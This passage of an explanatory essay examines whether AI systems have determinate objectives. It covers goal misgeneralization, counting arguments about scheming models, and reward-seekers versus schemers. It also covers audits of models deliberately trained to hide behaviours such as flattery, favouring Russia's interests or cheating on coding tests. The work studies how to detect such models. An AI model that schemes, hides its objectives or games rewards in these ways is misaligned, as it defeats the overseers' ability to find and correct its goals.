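Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

They describe each object by a list φ of ten features (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The object's value to the agent is

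v = φ · Sw,

where w is the list of ten numbers and S is a table called the saliency matrix. S makes some features easier to learn than others, and it lets training on one feature affect the value of another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). An object with a value of 0 has an even chance.

The simulation then repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that most increases

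J = p + τh(p),

where p is the probability of reaching the training goal and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The function h is largest when p is one half, so the second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Each stage of training starts with the w that the previous stage left behind. Finally, Brown and Young adjust S, τ and the starting value of w until the simulated choices match the real ones as closely as possible. These settings amount to 57 numbers, and all the agents share them. Two agents therefore get different predictions only if their training histories differ.

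The mathematics turns out to be simple when the maze has no unrewarded object. The direction of steepest increase is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ,

which is zero when v = 1/τ. Training raises the value of the goal to this level and then stops. The goal's features share the increase, and the features that are easier to learn get more of it.

Suppose the level is 1, all values start at 0, the agent learns shapes three times as fast as colours, and no feature affects another. Training on a red cross then adds 0.25 to the value of red and 0.75 to the value of crosses. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red already has a value of 0.25, which leaves only 0.75 to add. Red gets 0.19 of that and crosses get 0.56.

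| Training history | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The agent in the second row trained on crosses last, yet it would usually choose a blue diamond over a blue cross. If the training order were reversed, it would usually choose the cross.

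Using the whole data set, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88 per cent of clear-cut pairs, compared with 77 per cent for a version that considered only the last stage of training. The fit was almost as good for agents that Brown and Young had left out of the fitting, and settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training gave useful predictions for agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87 per cent, so order seems to account for only a small part of the variation.

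These results suggest that "Does it want crosses or red things?" can be a bad question, because the agent's choices are consistent with wanting both, to different degrees. The results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they did not directly measure how much its preferences would change if the same training started from different random weights.

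### Removing the ambiguity from training

Developers can look for situations in which the intended goal and its proxies require different actions, and train the agent on those, rather than leave its objective to inductive bias. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when this is guaranteed to succeed.

Suppose the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes, and the best possible return in any maze is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training is meant to maximise average return but rarely reaches the exact maximum. If it stops within 0.01 of the maximum, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of mazes that distinguish the goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, then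 some acceptable policy pursues the proxy after training. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

Their alternative uses regret, which is the best possible return in a maze minus the return the agent gets. An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains to make this worst-case regret as small as possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary puts the cheese somewhere else and keeps doing so until the mouse goes to it. An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets the worst-case regret down to 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 in any maze, and therefore at most 0.01 on average over any mix of mazes it meets after training.

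In experiments, ordinary training needed the cheese to be away from the corner in about 10 per cent of mazes before the mouse reliably sought it, while the regret-based methods needed 1 per cent or less. The most flexible adversary succeeded even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals, provided it could calculate regret exactly. In practice, an adversary usually has to estimate regret, for example by comparing the agent's return with the highest it has ever achieved in that maze. If the agent has never found the best route, this estimate is too low. In the game with keys and chests, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used such an estimate.

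The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes and the adversary can produce them. Even then, low regret does not rule out an agent that wants the reward itself or performs well for some other reason, since such an agent would also go to the cheese in every maze.

### The counting argument

If many objectives fit the training data, it can seem that an unintended one is likely simply because there are so many of them. An essay called *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general pattern. We are drawing from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, so unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to objectives, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

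1. Many objectives would lead to good performance in training.
2. Most of them are not the one the developers intended.
3. So, unless something favours the intended objective, training will probably produce another.

CoinRun and the theorems on reward ambiguity support the first premise. The second is plausible but vague, because there are infinitely many possible objectives and their proportions depend on how one counts them. The step to the conclusion is the most doubtful, because it assumes that training selects objectives roughly in proportion to their number.

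Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a version about schemers, which are AI systems that perform well in training to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, the stretch of time over which training scores its behaviour. To perform well, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal, which must be gold coins in the episode, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-run goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, so long as performing well now would help it achieve that goal later. On this argument, there are therefore "more" schemers that perform well than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect stochastic gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network's weights) to select a schemer.

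Carlsmith does not fully accept this inference. Training may find rare goals, just as car factories produce cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, 100 extra steps of training would be enough to overcome the difference, provided each step could halve the possibilities. Counting individual models may also be a mistake. Bob may eat Mexican food because he prefers it, even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and training could likewise favour or disfavour schemers as a class.

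Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still perform well, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid them all, we should take the possibility seriously. Based on all his arguments, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than people, and gets standard training on varied long-term tasks.

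### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 different functions give the right answer on every training example. Almost all of these functions get almost every other problem wrong. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would fail on new problems, but such networks do generalise.

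Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, though ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on a second set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, and their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalized well.

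Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. It works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers make dice so that each face is equally likely. If we apply it to every orientation in which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance often on a corner. If we apply it to "it happens or it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and we have no basis for choosing how to divide up the objectives an AI system might have.

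One answer to Belrose and Pope is that they should have counted settings of the weights instead of functions, because training selects weights and many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a learner has 100 bits of memory. A general rule for addition takes 20 bits and the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ settings implement the rule. Memorising the examples takes 60 bits and the other 40 determine the answers to new problems, so there are 2⁴⁰ ways of memorising, each with one setting. The ways of memorising outnumber the rule 2⁴⁰ to one, but the rule has 2⁴⁰ times as many settings as all of them combined, so counting settings predicts that the learner will generalise.

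This answer rescues the counting argument but makes it depend on how much memory each objective takes up in a real network, which can't be determined from the number of possible objectives. Perhaps "want paperclips" takes less memory than "do what the developers meant", or perhaps a network trained on human text already has a detailed concept of what people mean and can use it with little extra memory.

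Another answer is that addition networks generalise because engineers spent decades finding training methods that make networks generalise. Their success is therefore a poor guide to scheming, a problem that people have studied for less time and cannot check for as easily. An engineer can detect overfitting by testing an addition network on new sums, but a scheming model would pass tests like that.

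The parallel also concerns new examples of the same kind as the training examples. The CoinRun agent generalised well in that sense, because both "go right" and "get the coin" succeed in any new level with the coin at the end. It failed when the coin was somewhere else. So Belrose and Pope show that a large number of bad possibilities is not enough to make a bad result likely, but not that networks will favour the intended objective when the training data do not distinguish it from others.

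### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope think that counting goals appeals to people who already hold what they call goal realism, the view that a goal is something inside the system that explains its behaviour. In a simple version, the system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to the most basic factors in an explanation. If goals are more basic than behaviour, one could then treat different goals as equally likely without treating different ways of adding numbers as equally likely, and the parallel with overfitting would fail.

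Belrose and Pope oppose this with goal reductionism, the view that a trained system has many habits that different contexts trigger, and that talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot, a separate part that sets the goal for a general-purpose engine, because an engine that could pursue any goal would need a lot of information that is useless for the goal it has.

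They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system might not be what the system as a whole pursues. Imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it considers enough plans, it will find ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than become skilled at avoiding lawsuits. Its behavior depends on both the scorer and the plans the language model suggests.

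This is a good reason not to infer a system's objective from the component an engineer has labelled "objective", but a weaker reason to think that the system has no objective beyond its behaviour. The planner reliably picks plans with low scores, and someone who knew how both components worked could explain why it chose endless cleaning. One can reject the idea of a goal slot and still hold that goals are patterns in a system's internal computation.

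Belrose and Pope go further, suggesting that goals with precise contents do not exist. They discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly all the black dots around the frog are flies, snapping at black dots feeds it just as well, so natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other. They conclude that Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has one exact aim. But a selection process that favours neither of two aims can still produce a definite result. The training levels in CoinRun did not favour running right over getting the coin, yet the agent still ran right when the coin was placed elsewhere.

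Reductionism is attractive in practice because it directs attention to the behaviour in the training data, which people can study. On this view, training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is reassuring if developers know what those situations are. Evolution shaped human desires in conditions where they generally led to children, but many people with the same desires now choose to have few or none. Belrose and Pope themselves call it a major open question which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

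### Selection by behaviour

A behavioural selection model is an attempt to answer that question without assuming a goal slot. In this model, a motivation is a computation that predicts which actions will lead to some outcome and favours those actions. The model assumes that training strengthens whatever computations produce rewarded behaviour, so we should expect to find motivations that lead to their own reinforcement.

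Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a rating model. The causes and effects form a graph with one main path:

actions → tests passed and rating → reward → influence on the deployed system → long-term consequences

To see how well training will reinforce a motivation, one finds its target on the graph and asks whether an agent pursuing that target would get high reward. Three families do as well as possible:

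- **Fitness-seekers** want the reward, or influence over the deployed system, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- **Schemers** want something further along the path, such as paperclips in the distant future. They seek reward because it leads to influence, which will help them get what they want.
- **Kludges** combine several aims from earlier on the path, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the rater in another. Together, these aims produce the behaviour that earns the most reward.

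Ideal members of all three families behave alike in training, but an agent with the intended motivation may do worse. For example, if a programming task includes a mistaken test, an agent that writes the program its developers wanted will fail that test, while ideal members of the three families will write whatever passes.

Which family of objectives training produces matters because agents from different families may behave very differently later. An agent that cheats on tests because it wants reward might look for new ways to get reward after deployment, while one that cheats out of a few narrow habits probably would not. Some experiments could reveal an agent's objectives sooner. If developers credibly offered high reward for harmful behaviour, a reward-seeker would accept, but an agent that wanted to be deployed would refuse to keep the developers' trust.

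Since reward alone does not determine which family training produces, the model adds a prior, which covers everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely. Schemers can have many possible goals, which counts in their favor, as in the counting argument above. Fitness-seekers need less reasoning than schemers because they do not have to work out how reward serves some distant end. Kludges can rely on quick habits but may cope badly with new tasks. What a language model learned from text before reinforcement learning also matters. Reinforcement learning usually stops well before it has removed every motivation that earns less than the maximum reward, so the intended motivation may survive.

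The model's predictions depend heavily on the prior, which nobody knows in any detail, so the model is better for organising predictions than for making them. It also omits much of the path that training takes. For example, an agent that gets caught cheating early on might never try it again, even if a subtler form of cheating would have been rewarded. More importantly, the model leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own aims, or when many copies exchange ideas and keep memories. Culture and natural selection have both strongly shaped human motives, and the motives of AI systems might likewise keep changing after deployment.

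The model also does not imply that a network contains any structure resembling a motivation. Its definition of motivation covers any behaviour, since one can always say that in each context the system was motivated to do exactly what it did. Motivations in this sense help predict a system's choices, but they do not establish whether it has one objective rather than another.

### Determinate or predictable

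An objective can be determinate even if no one can predict it, just as a die that has landed under a cup already shows a definite number. A system's behaviour can also be predictable when it has no determinate objective, as with a program that only looks up its moves in a table.

Inductive bias makes the outcome of training partly predictable. In Brown and Young's mazes, a few dozen numbers and a training history were enough to predict most choices. But they got those numbers by training hundreds of agents, and they knew in advance that shape and colour were the features to look at. Training hundreds of versions of a large language model would be expensive, and the relevant features would be much harder to list. For such models, the arguments about counting, simplicity and speed give reasons to take some outcomes seriously, but they don't reliably predict which will occur.

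Inductive bias also makes the objective determinate between some candidates, because it settles the policy, including what the system does in situations that training never covered. The policy is enough to decide between the coin and the right-hand end of the level, although the answer may be a mixture of the two. But objectives that would lead to the same choices in every possible situation all fit the policy equally well. If any fact distinguishes them, it must be about how the network produces its choices or about something outside the network.

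Other people influence the result by choosing the network, the levels and the order of training, and an adversary that moves the cheese can change what the mouse ends up seeking. But this dependence is causal, because in these experiments training history affected the agents' choices only through the resulting weights.

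## Whether the objective can be read from a network's internals

Armstrong and Mindermann's two poker players make the same call, but anyone who could read their programs could tell which of them wanted Bob's money. Many researchers hope to read neural networks in a similar way. Suppose one model picks answers by predicting whether the user will approve, and another by predicting whether the answer will help. The two may behave alike throughout training. If their predictions rest on different computations, researchers could tell the models apart by inspecting them, before they meet a situation in which approval and help diverge. But a network is much harder to read than a short program because its weights are unlabeled numbers.

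### Information and use

Two of the main tools for this work are probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's weights or activations. An intervention changes the activations to see whether the output changes. Chalmers describes how researchers used both on a network that had learned the board game Othello. They trained a probe to tell from the activations whether a black tile was on square e4. When they changed the activations to the pattern that went with a white tile, the network made moves that suited one.

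The probe showed that information about the tile was present. That alone is weak evidence, since a network can carry information it never uses. The intervention showed that the network used the information. Philosophers have built theories of mental content on both ideas, holding either that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with or that it represents whatever it directs behaviour towards. Chalmers reports that few now expect either idea to be enough on its own.

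Goals are harder to probe for than the state of an Othello board, because a probe has to be trained on activations with correct labels. The researchers who trained the Othello probe could look up the true state of the board, but nobody can look up what a network is pursuing. Suppose engineers had labelled the CoinRun agent's activations "seeking the coin" because training rewarded the coin. Their probe would have learned to give that label to an agent that was running to the right. For this reason, Chalmers thinks probing works for states resembling beliefs but does not obviously extend to goals, unless we have independent information about what the goals are.

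### A goal given in the prompt

One way to get that information is to tell the system what to pursue. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text drawings of mazes, from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, with letters marking the agent and the goal. They told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time.

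A probe trained on activations from just before the model began to reason predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. About 70 per cent of these predictions were right. Combined into a map, they marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the probe's top prediction for the goal was on average less than two steps from its true position.

Researchers can use such a map to investigate whether a bad move comes from an inaccurate picture of the maze or from not pursuing the goal. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

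This evidence is weaker than it looks. About 87 per cent of the moves were optimal in the real maze, a higher share than in the decoded one. Of the moves that were mistakes in the decoded maze, between 61 and 87 per cent were right in the real one, depending on the maze's size. The probe must therefore have missed some of the model's information about the maze. Some of the agreement could also be chance, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open maze.

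The interventions also don't show that the decoded map guides the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7×7 mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They copied activations from the model's run on one maze into its run on the other. Copying a single layer did not change the move in any of 456 attempts, while copying all the layers always changed it. They infer that the information is spread across layers. But copying every layer at the maze symbols gives the model nearly everything it would have had from reading the other maze, so the change in move shows only that the model uses its prompt.

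Even a perfect map would show only where the goal square is, and a model told to avoid that square would need the same information. The square is a goal because of how the rest of the network uses its location. Nobody had to find out how the network used it here, because the prompt had already specified what the model was supposed to do.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to recover the instructions themselves. They trained an interpreter, a modified copy of the model under study, to turn activations recorded during a response into a list of the instructions behind it, including hidden ones. Their scoring gave the interpreter credit for each instruction it recovered and penalised it for inventing others. The interpreter averaged 0.754 out of 1, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier method. The correct answers again came from the prompts. Gressel and colleagues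 distinguish the instructions that a model represents from those that steer its response, and present their method as a first step towards finding those that steer the response.

### Goals that no prompt mentions

Another test by Arghal and colleagues suggests that a model's aims may not come only from its prompt. They put a key in a maze with no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. A probe trained to find the goal square would not have revealed the model's attraction to keys.

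Training can produce readable information about goals that nobody has stated. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals. The records of their behaviour did not mention the subgoals, but simple probes could identify the current subgoal from the network's activations, with an accuracy that rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent around the middle layers. However, these subgoals belonged to the agents in the records. Predicting an agent's next action requires information about its goal, whether or not the network has the same goal.

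### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read networks' goals from their weights and failed. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then trained probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable estimate, the probes did no better than chance.

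Different mechanisms can do the same job, which is called multiple realisability. A wind-up watch and a quartz watch both keep time, although one has a mainspring and the other a battery. Two networks might both seek cheese but have very different weights. This can happen even when the networks compute exactly the same function. If two units in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) swap places and keep their connections, the list of weights changes but the function does not (*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, 2026). Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders, so a probe will be unreliable if it depends on the first number in the list having the same meaning in every network.

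Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their probes may have had the wrong inductive bias, but they think the deeper reason is that networks do not directly encode goals. Other experiments favour the first explanation. In *MLDS* (2021), a small neural network identified which of five sources had produced another network's training data, using only that network's raw weights, and was right at least 99 per cent of the time. With 100 sources it was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. A decision tree, another common kind of classifier, was right only 3 per cent of the time on the same weights, so it failed to extract information that the neural network could. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) notes that weights also contain irrelevant variation from the training process. A method designed to handle this variation matched models to descriptions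 of their training data with 89.8 per cent accuracy.

These classifiers identified training data, which is not the same as an objective. A more direct objection to Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is that a network's weights fix its policy, so anyone who had one of their networks could feed it points from both tasks and see which points it sorted correctly. If it sorted only one set correctly, the weights contained the answer and the probe had failed to find it. If it sorted both correctly, the two kinds of network may not have differed in any way worth calling a difference in goals. Either way, the probes' failure does not show that goals are not encoded.

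Multiple realisability means that different mechanisms can implement the same objective, just as two programs can clearly both sort a list while using different methods. A goal detector built for one network may therefore not work on another. This does not make objectives indeterminate, which would require one mechanism to fit several objectives equally well.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers test how well they can detect hidden objectives by training models to have them, then asking investigators who don't know the objective to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model using a reward model (a program that scores answers) with exploitable flaws. The trained model had the objective of exploiting such flaws, and they trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams of investigators found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

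Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had been further trained not to confess to it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The most successful tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second language model to write many different opening passages for the model under investigation to continue, and did not look inside that model.

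Tools that read or altered activations did less well. In the easiest group of models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. In the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. They sometimes gave useful leads. With only a chat interface, the agent uncovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret. It succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that supplied varied prompts. In another case, the features pointed to programming competitions, a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and didn't discover the cheating.

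These results show that reading internals is currently not the best way to find a planted behaviour. The internals may still contain the information, because the agent often failed to use evidence that it had. Narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than ordinary training, so the same tools could do worse on objectives that arise by accident.

In these tests, a guess counts as correct if it matches what the trainers put in. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each model displayed its trained behaviour more than the original model did, but that behaviour may still fit several objectives. A model trained to flatter could be trying to please people, or it could have a habit of flattery that serves no further aim. An auditor who correctly guessed what the CoinRun agent's designers had rewarded would have said "the coin", but would have been wrong about the agent's objective.

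### Asking the model

A model might also be able to report its objective. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer to a factual question and then admitted the mistake when asked. They then gave the model longer tasks and instructed it to pursue an objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more, and to keep that objective secret.

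When questioned afterwards, the model with extra training almost always admitted to having a hidden objective. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases a test catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.98 out of 1. The model without that training always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. The trained model also revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

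This is an impressive way to make models more honest, but it is weaker evidence on whether models can report what they pursue. The correct answer depended on whether the instructions contained a hidden objective, and the model admitted to one whether or not it had carried it out. In a further test, the original GPT-4.1 did the tasks and the trained version answered questions about them. Its answers were less complete, but still much better than the original model's. Since it had not done the tasks, it must have got its answers largely from the written record, where an objective acquired in training would not appear. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to such objectives, partly because a model may learn to pursue something without being able to put it into words.

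### Translating activations into English

A newer method is meant to put a model's internal states into words without relying on the model's honesty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a few English phrases, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from those phrases. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original. According to the summary on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), AI investigators with this tool did better than others at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

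Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being true. In one test they discuss, the phrases described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized", worked out the corresponding change in the activations and applied it to the model, which then made different choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the phrases had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model would have reacted in the same way if the activation had represented its instructions or merely disposed it towards a certain output.

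The test therefore shows that the activation affects the choice, but not what kind of state the activation is. Goals raise the same difficulty, because changing a model's beliefs about how to reach a goal can redirect its behaviour as effectively as changing the goal. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but that long training could make some auditing results worse. One would expect this if descriptions that help reconstruction do not always help an investigator.

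### A log of goals and beliefs

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious aim, thought logging, in which a separate program would use the facts about an AI system's computation to list its goals, beliefs and other attitudes as they changed. In his example of a chess program, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log has to record the kind of attitude as well as its subject, because a system that represents a war may want one or may believe that one has started.

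Existing methods can only partly identify a network's objectives from its internals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts and traits. One feature in a language model was active when the model was sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having sycophancy as a goal, or even having the concept. The reasoning that models write out sometimes includes goals, but it can misrepresent the process that produced the answer and is likely to leave out a great deal.

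A full log would also require a theory of which facts about a system amount to having a goal. Chalmers mentions a common principle that, roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. On this principle, as in the poker game, nobody can work out a system's goals without knowing its beliefs. The decoded maps are therefore useful despite their faults, because they give independent evidence about the beliefs. Chalmers adds that theories based on how a state is used often leave several interpretations open.

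Chalmers also has reasons to doubt that a system's internals are enough. If a state represents what it correlates with, then what it represents depends partly on the system's surroundings. From the mouse's weights, an engineer could work out that a certain unit responds to yellow wedges in the image, but not whether the wedges were cheese. Chalmers also expects Putnam's argument about water, if it is right, to apply to AI.

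His simplest solution is to also give the logging program facts about the surroundings, though it may be unclear in advance which facts matter, and some may be unknown. Another is to log only the narrow content that duplicates have in common. He suggests that in practice a description such as "the clear liquid around here" can often replace "water" with little loss.

A log of narrow content would record that the identical mice in the cheese and soap mazes are both trying to reach the yellow wedge, which would be enough to predict where each would run. Someone who thinks that one mouse is after cheese and the other after soap would call the log incomplete. Inspecting the networks more closely could not settle that disagreement, because the networks are identical.

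## Goals as the best interpretation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever goals the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it, so they doubt that a goal is the kind of thing one could find by searching a network. An engineer who found nothing in the mouse's network that represented "get the cheese" would have learned something about how the mouse works, but the mouse might still want cheese. On this view, whether the mouse's objective is determinate depends on whether one interpretation is best, and on what makes it best.

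### The intentional stance and radical interpretation

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance towards a thermostat calculates how its metal strip will bend as the room cools. Someone taking the design stance relies on what its makers built it to do. Someone taking the intentional stance supposes that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, and predicts that it will turn on the heating. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). To exclude the simplest devices, he added that talk of beliefs and desires must explain the system better than the physical or design stance does.

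Davidson came to a similar view through radical interpretation, the task of understanding a speaker whose language one does not know. The interpreter has to work out at the same time what the speaker's words mean and what he believes. Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there was to learn about both. Lewis's interpreter has much the same task, but can also use facts about the speaker's brain as evidence.

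Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the view to language agents, which are language models that other software equips with memories and plans. One such agent lived in a simulated town called Smallville, and its initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, then worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little apart from the party unifies these many conversations. The agent's designers had also written the goal into a file, so the case does not show that the agent's behaviour alone would have made the interpretation right, though an interpretationist would say that it would.

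### Beliefs and desires come in pairs

On one principle, a system desires whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held a similar view of belief, that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Each definition refers to the other attitude, so an interpreter cannot work out the desires first and then the beliefs.

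Suppose the mouse comes to a fork and turns left. It may want cheese and believe that the cheese is on the left, or it may want to avoid cheese and believe that the cheese is on the right. Turning left makes sense either way. The experimenter can then add a window that shows the cheese on the left. If the mouse still turns left, she can maintain that it is avoiding cheese only by claiming that it believes what it sees on the left is on the right. By attributing enough mistaken beliefs like this one, she could defend the same interpretation whatever the mouse did.

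Interpretationists exclude such readings by the principle of charity, under which, other things equal, an interpretation is better if it makes the subject's beliefs mostly true and its actions mostly reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann would point out that this principle did not come from watching the mouse. An interpretationist can agree, since she holds that charity is part of what it means to want something, and so that there is no hidden fact about the mouse's desires that a charitable interpretation might miss.

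Seeing Alice play more poker would help us tell whether she wants Bob's money or wants to flatter him by losing, which the principle of charity does not help with because both goals are reasonable. If she gets another strong hand and Bob looks nervous, she will call if she wants his money and fold if she wants to lose.

### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a measure. A system scores highly for a utility function if the supposition that it is pursuing that function predicts its choices much better than chance. The prediction also depends on how competent the system is, so they consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which keeps other assumptions out of the prediction. For one choice among n options, the predicted probability of choosing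 d after observing s is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum covers all the options d′, E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from choosing d, and β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system almost always chooses the best option. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n),

where the average E is over what the system actually does. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.) When there are several decisions, the score adds up a term for each.

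In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is then e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which is 0.8 when β = log 2, the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour. The average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for guessing at random, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

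Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged because the best β halves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. They note that the score could be given a minus sign whenever a system does worse than chance.

They also tested the measure on an agent that had to cross a windy grid of 40 squares to reach a goal region without going over a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. This policy scored lower for the reward function the researchers had written as the region grew, because more policies would have done well by that function. But the score stayed high when they used whichever utility function maximised it. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares,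 so a function that valued only those squares predicted its moves better than the original reward function did.

If the measure is taken at face value, the best interpretation of this agent is therefore that it wants the nearest squares, although its policy was optimal for reaching any of the four. One could test this by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agent went to the others. The result would not change the agent's score, because the measure only covers behaviour in the environment where it is applied. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early move takes them to different parts of the environment.

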